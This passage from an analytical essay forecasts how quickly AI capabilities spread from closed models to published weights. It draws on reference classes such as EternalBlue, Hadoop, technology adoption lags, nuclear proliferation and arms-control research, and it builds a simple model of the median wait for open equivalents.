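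Somebody therefore turned a leaked file into a worldwide attack in four weeks. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, so the case is better evidence of what skilled hackers can do than of what amateurs can do. The victims had also had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix. *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) reported alarm among security experts on the day of the leak. Microsoft replied that night, correctly, that it had already patched the flaws, but many users had not installed the patches.

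EternalBlue exploited flaws that one update could fix. An AI model that finds flaws by itself can move on to others, so no single update would make it harmless.

### How long free equivalents took

Programmers often write a free program that does the same job as a commercial one. The table gives three well-known examples.

| Original | Started or announced | Free equivalent | First usable release | Lag |
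|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix, AT&T's operating system | 1969 | Linux | 1994 | 25 years |
| Photoshop, Adobe's image editor | 1990 | GIMP | 1996 | 6 years |
| MapReduce, Google's system for spreading a calculation over many computers | December 2004 | Hadoop | April 2006 | 16 months |

For much of the 25 years between Unix and Linux, nobody was trying to write a free equivalent of Unix. The GNU project began that work in 1983. In 1991 a student, Linus Torvalds, released the first version of his kernel (the core of an operating system). GNU had by then written many of the other parts, and Torvalds reached version 1.0 less than three years later. DeepSeek had a similar head start when it matched OpenAI's o1.

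Hadoop is the best match for AI. Google kept MapReduce on its own machines but published a paper about it, and outside programmers built their own version from the description. The 16-month lag is within the range of 4 to 23 months for the AI replications described earlier. But the imitators succeeded in all these cases. A fair sample would have a longer average lag because it would include commercial programs that still have no good free equivalent. An equivalent may also be worse than the original. Most professional designers, for example, still pay for Photoshop.

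### Software that stays on the seller's computers

From about 2000, companies increasingly sold software as an online service. The program runs on the seller's computers and the customer sees only the results, so the customer has no program file to copy. A customer can still share a password, but the seller can detect this and close the account.

The survey figures aren't enough to tell how much copying this prevented. BSA's estimate of the value of unlicensed software fell from $62.7 billion in 2013 to $46.3 billion in 2017, but BSA warns that exchange rates cause some of the changes in its dollar figures. The 2007 study also left out software sold as a service, while the 2017 one included some of it. Counting more software that people can hardly copy lowers the unlicensed share even if nobody changes their behaviour.

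Companies sell closed AI models in the same way, which protects the models just as well from copying but less well from imitation. Someone who uses an online accounting service can see what it does but still needs programmers to write another one, whereas an AI developer can use distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's outputs.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy the model much as they copied software on disks. But most programs run on a computer people already own, while the largest models need expensive accelerators. Ordinary programs also need updates from their makers, without which they become easier to attack and eventually stop working on new computers. Weights don't need updates, so Kimi K3 should work as well in ten years as it does today, though it won't know about events after its training.

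Developers can learn less from published weights than from published source code. Thousands of programmers have read, corrected and added to the source code of Linux. An open-weight model comes with no such code for its skills, so people can train it further but can't find the lines responsible for a skill and improve them.

### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Economists have measured how long technologies take to come into use around the world. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. They defined the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Few records give the second date, so they inferred it from the way use grew. Leaving out the terms for national income, their equation is

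log(use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − T)

where t is the year and T is the year of adoption. The last term rises at a rate of c/(t − T), which is c one year after adoption but only c/20 after 20 years. If use is still rising steeply, the country probably started recently. They estimated b and c from American data, then found the T that best fitted each other country.

The estimated adoption dates for steam and motor ships were 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags ranged from 25 to 171 years. Across all the technologies, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gave an average of 45 years. For every ten years later a technology was invented, its lag was about 4.3 years shorter.

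The method is rough. Nearly a third of the 2008 estimates dated a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before its invention, and the economists dropped those.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, applied a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, with huge differences between technologies:

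| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The 4G figure measures how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. According to the paper's summary, lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000, but the only two post-2000 technologies in the data have lags of two and seven years, so the 15-year figure probably describes a wider group of technologies. Solar power and electric cars show that a recent invention can still spread slowly when people have to buy expensive equipment.

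Fink and colleagues found that even after developing countries adopted technologies, they used them about 53 per cent as intensively as rich countries did.

### Electricity and aircraft carriers

A technology with many uses can take especially long to deliver its full benefits. Economists call electricity, steam engines and computers general-purpose technologies, because they keep improving, work in many industries and need changes in other technologies to be fully useful. American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about four decades after the key inventions. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe found similar delays in armed forces. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board.

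Ding and Dafoe compared electricity with submarines, which have few uses. The US Navy got its first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them. Russia kept fairly close to Britain in submarines, but it had few electrical engineers and companies and fell far behind in electrifying its forces. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones.

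They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the advances of the early 2010s. The estimate rests on one detailed case, and they cite some evidence that such delays have become shorter. But they make a good objection to Michael Horowitz, who expected commercial AI to spread quickly to armed forces. Just as buying one generator does not electrify an army, getting a copy of a model may not change an army much.

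Horowitz's own theory partly allows for this. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation must change to use it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was proud of its battleships and used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and learned to use the carrier as a moving airfield. Horowitz also argues that younger organisations tend to adapt more easily.

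### Is AI a normal technology?

By these standards, AI reached people extremely fast. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used it every week, about one person in nine worldwide. Companies are adopting AI more slowly. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census Bureau figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, six points a year, half of American firms would use AI in the spring of 2031, though adoption often speeds up in the middle of a technology's spread.

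People also use AI for only a small part of their work. According to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, about 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours, so he assumes that AI makes people about 25 per cent more productive while they use it. The survey data are from 2024, so the share of hours is probably higher now.

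Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this kind of evidence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Their "diffusion" means wide use, which may come long after people have access. In an example from Jotwell, a legal scholars' review site, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the speed of diffusion depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so society has many chances to intervene.

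The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology* in its response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The first is that advanced AI will be slow to spread. Authors from both sides then wrote a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI Futures Project expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. The two sides agree on more about the next few years than one might expect. The joint essay's abstract says that AI will keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029 and will remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability (Kapoor 2025).

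The ChatGPT figures favour the AI Futures Project's view of how quickly people get and try a new model, and the figures on work hours favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how quickly it changes the economy. Neither set of figures shows what would happen if a model could do most of the work of fitting itself into a company, since that work is a large part of what slows adoption today.

### Why one skilled group is enough

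The average time is a poor guide to how soon dangerous uses could begin. Suppose 1,000 groups want to misuse a new model and take five years on average to learn how. If 1 per cent of them learn within a month, ten groups can attack by then, despite the five-year average.

Most of the obstacles in this section are also smaller for such a group, which has no senior officers to offend, no factory to rebuild and no customers to protect from mistakes. It also wants only one of the technology's many uses, so its task is more like building a submarine than electrifying a country. Russia managed to build submarines even though it lacked the industry to electrify the country.

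Reliability also matters less to attackers. Suppose an attack with a downloaded model works one time in ten. A hospital could not use a system that fails that often, but an attacker could try again. AISI estimated a cost of $46 for one long attempt on its simulated network, so a success would cost about $460 on average. Real attacks would cost more, because failed attempts can alert defenders.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that society can control AI when people deploy it therefore works well for hospitals and banks, which answer to regulators and courts, but less well for a group that runs a downloaded model in secret. Society can still make the targets harder to attack, but that depends on ordinary organisations adopting new defences, so the slow average pace of adoption does matter here. The attackers behind WannaCry took 28 days to use EternalBlue, and many of their victims had not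 installed a free fix 59 days after its release. A forecaster should therefore use the fastest adopters to estimate how soon attackers will use a new capability, and the slowest to estimate how soon defenders will protect themselves against it.

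## How can these cases be combined into a forecast?

The cases suggest intervals from a few minutes to 61 years, so averaging them would be pointless. The intervals differ so much partly because the tasks differed. Someone who installs a program from a borrowed disk copies a finished product, while Chinese engineers who wanted a better jet engine had to work out how to make one.

An AI capability that starts in a closed model reaches everyone in stages. Another developer reproduces it and publishes the weights, people copy the weights, and then they put the model to use. A forecaster can match each past case to one of these stages and use it to forecast only that stage.

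### Matching cases to stages

| Case | Cost of one more copy | Scarce inputs | Tacit knowledge | Legal barriers | Needed to use it | Interval suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Uranium or plutonium | High | Treaty, export controls, sanctions | Aircraft or missiles | 4 years to the second state, 61 to the tenth |
| Jet engines | High | Alloys, machine tools | Very high | Export licences | Aircraft, spare parts | Under 3 years in the 1940s, 25 to 28 recently |
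| Stealth aircraft | Very high | Coatings, precise tooling | Very high | Secrecy, export bans | Pilots, airfields, constant upkeep | 34 years |
| Biosimilars | Moderate | The right cell line | Moderate | Patents, 12 years' exclusivity, approval | A prescription | 8 to 10 years to develop |
| Generic pills | Very low | Few | Low | Patents, approval | A prescription | 3 to 5 years to develop |
| Cryptography | Almost nothing | None | Low | Export controls until 2000 | An ordinary computer | Days to copy |
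| Commercial software | Almost nothing | None | Low to copy, higher to rewrite | Copyright | An ordinary computer | Minutes to copy, 16 months to 25 years to rewrite |
| Closed AI model | Nothing to copy | Advanced chips | Moderate | Chip controls, terms of service | An account | 4 to 23 months to an open equivalent |
| Published AI weights | Almost nothing | None | Low | Licences that rarely bind | Chips, which people can rent | Hours to copy |

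Nuclear weapons, jet engines, stealth aircraft and biosimilars help forecast reproduction, because every newcomer had to rebuild the technology from incomplete information. Free rewrites of commercial programs, such as Hadoop, are also reproductions. Cryptography, generic pills and pirated software help forecast copying. Generics fit this stage least well, since their makers spend most of the three to five years on testing and manufacturing, not on working out the molecule. The adoption lags that Comin and Hobijn measured, about 45 years on average, help forecast use.

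A similar division appears in research on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use that history to draw lessons for AI. Several compare advanced chips with uranium, but Sastry and colleagues, who make this comparison, point out that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

### From one developer's wait to everyone's

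Suppose n developers are independently trying to reproduce a capability, and each has the same chance of succeeding in any month if it hasn't already. Let m be the median time for one developer, by which it has an even chance of having succeeded. The chance that a given developer is still trying after t months is then 2^(−t/m), and the chance that all n are still trying is 2^(−nt/m). This falls to one half when t = m/n.

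If a developer publishes the weights with probability p each time it succeeds, only that share of successes counts, so

median wait for published weights = m/(np)

With m = 24 months and n = 5, the wait is 4.8 months if everyone publishes (p = 1) and 12 months if p = 0.4. Copying then adds a few hours. Skilled attackers took 28 days to turn the leaked EternalBlue program into a worldwide attack, so a forecaster might add a month for the first harmful use, for a total of about 13 months when p = 0.4.

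Nuclear weapons spread differently, because one state's success gives the others nothing. Suppose five states each start a bomb programme with the same median of 24 months. The median wait for the first success is still 4.8 months, but the median wait for any particular state is 24 months. It takes about 71 months to reach an even chance that all five have succeeded, and a sixth state that never started a programme would still have no bomb.

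The time until somebody publishes could be much shorter or longer than the median. If the median is 12 months, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody publishes within two months and a 10 per cent chance that nobody has published after 40 months. The formula assumes that developers keep making models at this level and decide each time whether to publish. If each developer decides only once, the median rises to 13.5 months, and there is an 8 per cent chance that nobody ever publishes.

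The value of m is hard to determine. When people measure how long open models take to match a closed one, they record the time to the first published equivalent, which is already m/(np). A forecaster who used a measured lag of six months as m, with the same n and p, would get three months, because she would count the effect of several competing developers twice. Nobody records how long the slower developers would have taken, so 24 months is an assumption, though it gives a wait of 12 months, which is within the range of 4 to 23 months observed for AI models.

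### When the assumptions fail

No developer can reproduce a frontier model in its first week of trying. If each developer needs at least six months, and the median for one developer is still 24 months, the wait in the example rises from 12 months to 15.

Developers also depend on the same resources. *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) estimated that the cost of matching GPT-3 fell significantly within two years, as chips became better value and people published free software and details of their methods. Even so, only well-funded companies, and collaborations that included them, built such models. They all needed many chips, so a shortage would have delayed them all. If a shared bottleneck makes five developers behave like two independent ones, the wait in the example becomes 30 months.

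Developers may also stop publishing. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) found that researchers at first made GPT-3-like models through small changes to existing methods and released none of the models. Most people could not get the weights of such a model until Meta shared OPT-175B with outside researchers in May 2022. If p falls to 0.1, the wait in the example is four years.

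| Change to the example | Median wait in months |
|---|---|
| None (n = 5, m = 24, p = 0.4) | 12 |
| Each developer needs at least six months | 15 |
| Controls double m for every developer | 24 |
| Shared bottlenecks make five developers act like two | 30 |
| p falls to 0.1 | 48 |

Real developers differ in both speed (m) and openness (p). The median wait is then 1 divided by the sum of p/m over all developers. Suppose two leading companies have m = 3 months and publish 5 per cent of the time, and three open developers have m = 12 months and publish 90 per cent of the time. The sum is 2 × 0.05/3 + 3 × 0.9/12 = 0.033 + 0.225 = 0.258, which gives a median wait of 3.9 months. The slower open developers contribute nearly seven times as much to that sum as the faster closed ones.

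If export controls double m for the three open developers, the wait rises to 6.9 months. If those developers instead start publishing only 10 per cent of the time, a change they could make overnight, it rises to 17 months. A ninefold increase in their m would have the same effect, but controls are unlikely to raise m that much. In Moonshot's worst case, the November chip rule would double the time between its major models, or a little more.

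The number of developers depends on how much compute the capability needs. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists this among the main unknowns. If important capabilities need far more compute than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and n would be a handful of companies whose governments might forbid publication. If they need very little, small groups could develop destabilising weapons themselves, and openness would hardly matter. Even if 100 developers each publish only 5 per cent of the time, with m still at 24 months, the wait is 4.8 months.

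### What the cases would have predicted

A forecaster can test a reference class by applying it to earlier AI models. The table divides one interval from each case by the time until an open model matched each of GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1. A value of 1 is a perfect forecast, and a value of 10 means the forecast was ten times too long. The last row uses the median gap between the first and second drugs of a new type in the late 1990s.

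| Reference class | Forecast in months | GPT-3 (actual: 23) | GPT-4 (actual: 16) | o1 (actual: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, first to second state | 49 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 12 |
| Jet engines, Soviet copy of the Nene | 31 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Jet engines, China's WS-15 | 324 | 14 | 20 | 81 |
| Stealth, F-117 to J-20 | 408 | 18 | 26 | 102 |
| Biosimilars, development time | 108 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 27 |
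| Software, MapReduce to Hadoop | 16 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Rival drugs | 14 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

Forecasts based on modern engines, stealth aircraft and biosimilars would have been much too long every time. Forecasts based on the copying cases would have been too short, because people can pirate a program in minutes, but OpenAI has never published the weights of any of these three models.

Hadoop and rival drugs come closest, which makes sense because in both cases capable teams knew what they were aiming for and could buy what they needed. But Hadoop is easy to pick in hindsight. The other two software examples took 6 and 25 years, and the median for rival drugs in the 1970s was more than ten years. The test is therefore better at ruling out classes than at confirming one.

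The answers also depend on what counts as a match. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. The public could not download Gopher, and the 23 months in the table are the time until OPT-175B. If seven months stands for m/n and 23 for m/(np), then p was about 0.3, close to the 0.4 in the worked example. Each number is a single observation of something that varies widely, so the agreement may be luck.

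*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Its results support the finding that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but Anthropic's closed Claude 3 Opus had clearly passed GPT-4 by March 2024, after 12 months. It also finds that DeepSeek-R1 did not fully catch up with o1. If the lag behind o1 was 8.5 months, as Cloutier and colleagues measured, the Hadoop forecast was about twice the actual lag instead of four times.

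### Forecasting AI from AI

The obvious alternative is to use the lags between earlier AI models. This has the great advantage that the technology, the companies and the ways of copying are the same. A forecaster who had averaged the lags of all earlier language models in the record would have done about as well as one who used Hadoop:

- For GPT-3, she would have had only GPT-2's lag of 6 months. The actual lag was nearly four times as long.
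- For GPT-4, she would have forecast 14.5 months, and the actual lag was 16.
- For o1, she would have forecast 15 months, nearly four times too long.

The record has since become more useful because researchers now measure the gap continually. Epoch AI's averages of three to four months are a good forecast, but only of the backward-looking lag.

Extending a trend in the lag is riskier. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a blog post by an AI vendor, fitted a line to one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Doubleword warned that a single benchmark is not enough and repeated the fit on 18. On 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count.

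Even without a trend, the next replication could easily fall outside the range of the five on record, which took from 4 to 23 months. If it is drawn from the same pool, it has a one in six chance of taking longer than any of them, because each of the six is equally likely to be the longest. It has the same chance of being the shortest, which leaves about a two in three chance that it will take between 4 and 23 months.

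The next case may differ from those in the record, which includes no period when followers were unable to raise more money. Costs have risen throughout, from about $50,000 for the copy of GPT-2 to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model today. The lag has still stayed short, presumably because followers raised more money too.

If the leaders' spending grew tenfold relative to the followers', the followers would fall roughly one to two years further behind. Some followers would probably also give up, which would reduce n and lengthen the wait further.

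Forecasts based on a short record would have been wrong for jet engines, because the technology became more difficult, and were wrong for nuclear weapons, because later states had different motives from the early ones. Forecasts of AI could fail for similar reasons if training comes to need skills that are hard to pass on, or if the remaining open developers decide that publishing is no longer in their interest.

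### Picking the class that suits the conclusion

The same history can support opposite forecasts. Supporters of controls cite the small number of nuclear states, but the philosopher Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies who got into Los Alamos during the wartime bomb project. He expects that even with security that strict, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

One way to limit this freedom is to choose cases by their features. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four features: security or safety risks, both civilian and military uses, high barriers to competing in development, and physical assets that governments can control. Nuclear technology has all four, and encryption has only the first two. He then suggests which history would help in each of three possible futures for AI. If dangerous AI needs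 great resources and controllable equipment, he looks to nuclear governance. If AI poses little risk, he looks to the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to develop, he prefers the example of genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on a temporary halt and then on safety rules, and he warns against repeating the encryption controls.

Vermeer concludes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them". His features work well when applied to stages of AI instead of to AI as a whole, which again groups training with nuclear technology and published weights with encryption. His sample is less convincing. It has only four technologies, which he chose mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, so the list reflects which comparisons were popular. He was also asking how to govern AI, not how fast it would spread.

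Vaynman and Volpe (2023) selected their cases more carefully in *Dual Use Deception*, an article on arms control. They first decided to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They applied this rule to five existing lists and checked the result against the texts of arms-control agreements from 1816 to 2010, which gave them 24 technologies. They then rated how easily an outsider can tell each one's military uses from its civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it.

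Their rule leaves out stealth, propulsion and cryptography because these support weapons but are not weapons themselves. They acknowledge that most of the excluded technologies would have fitted their theory, but argue that including them would have overstated the evidence, since states had little reason to limit them. Few people who compare AI with past technologies say which cases they left out or what difference it made. Their rule would include only nuclear weapons from the table at the start of this section.

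Vaynman and Volpe find that arms control is hardest in what they call the "dead zone", where a technology is in wide use and its military versions look like its civilian ones. Inspectors then have to see a great deal to catch cheating, and states fear that the inspectors will learn too much. Vaynman and Volpe place drones and cyber weapons in this zone and expect AI to join them. Some technologies have changed category. Military rockets became easier to tell from space launchers around 1970, while satellites became harder to classify, so even a well-chosen reference class can become outdated.

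Because some technologies changed category, the data contain 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 of them, moderate in one and neutral in five. None counts against it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they devised the theory and also did the rating. They measured whether states could agree on limits, which bears on m and p in the formula but gives no interval.

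For AI, they suggest that governments regulate what states do with a technology instead of who has it, and accept that they can react only after a violation. A ban on publishing weights partly fits this advice. Publication could be detected without inspecting a developer's computers, but by then it would be too late to stop others from copying the weights.

Hatz defends comparing even very different technologies. She argues that the nuclear example gives people concepts such as deterrence, warns them about policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also reports the standard objections that there is only one nuclear history and that nobody can rerun it with a different policy. Her defence is reasonable for policy but doesn't extend to forecasting. A warning can be useful even if AI resembles the bomb only slightly, but an interval of 61 years helps a forecast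 only if the causes of the delay are also present in AI.

Other authors choose comparisons to suit their questions. Pruet and colleagues consider the early Cold War the closest parallel, because several new technologies then forced governments to rethink their security. Makrehchi uses nuclear technology for AI's risks, the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects and earlier computing for how people adopt it. These choices are sensible for their purposes, but neither set provides a number to use in a forecast.

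A forecaster who can choose freely from the table of past predictions can get any answer from 14 months to 34 years. To guard against this, she can write down what a comparable case must have in common with AI before she looks at the intervals, then report every case that qualifies. For reproduction, she might require that outsiders wanted the product, could buy everything they needed and faced no law against making their own version. Hadoop, GIMP and Linux all meet that test, but GIMP took 6 years and Linux took 25.
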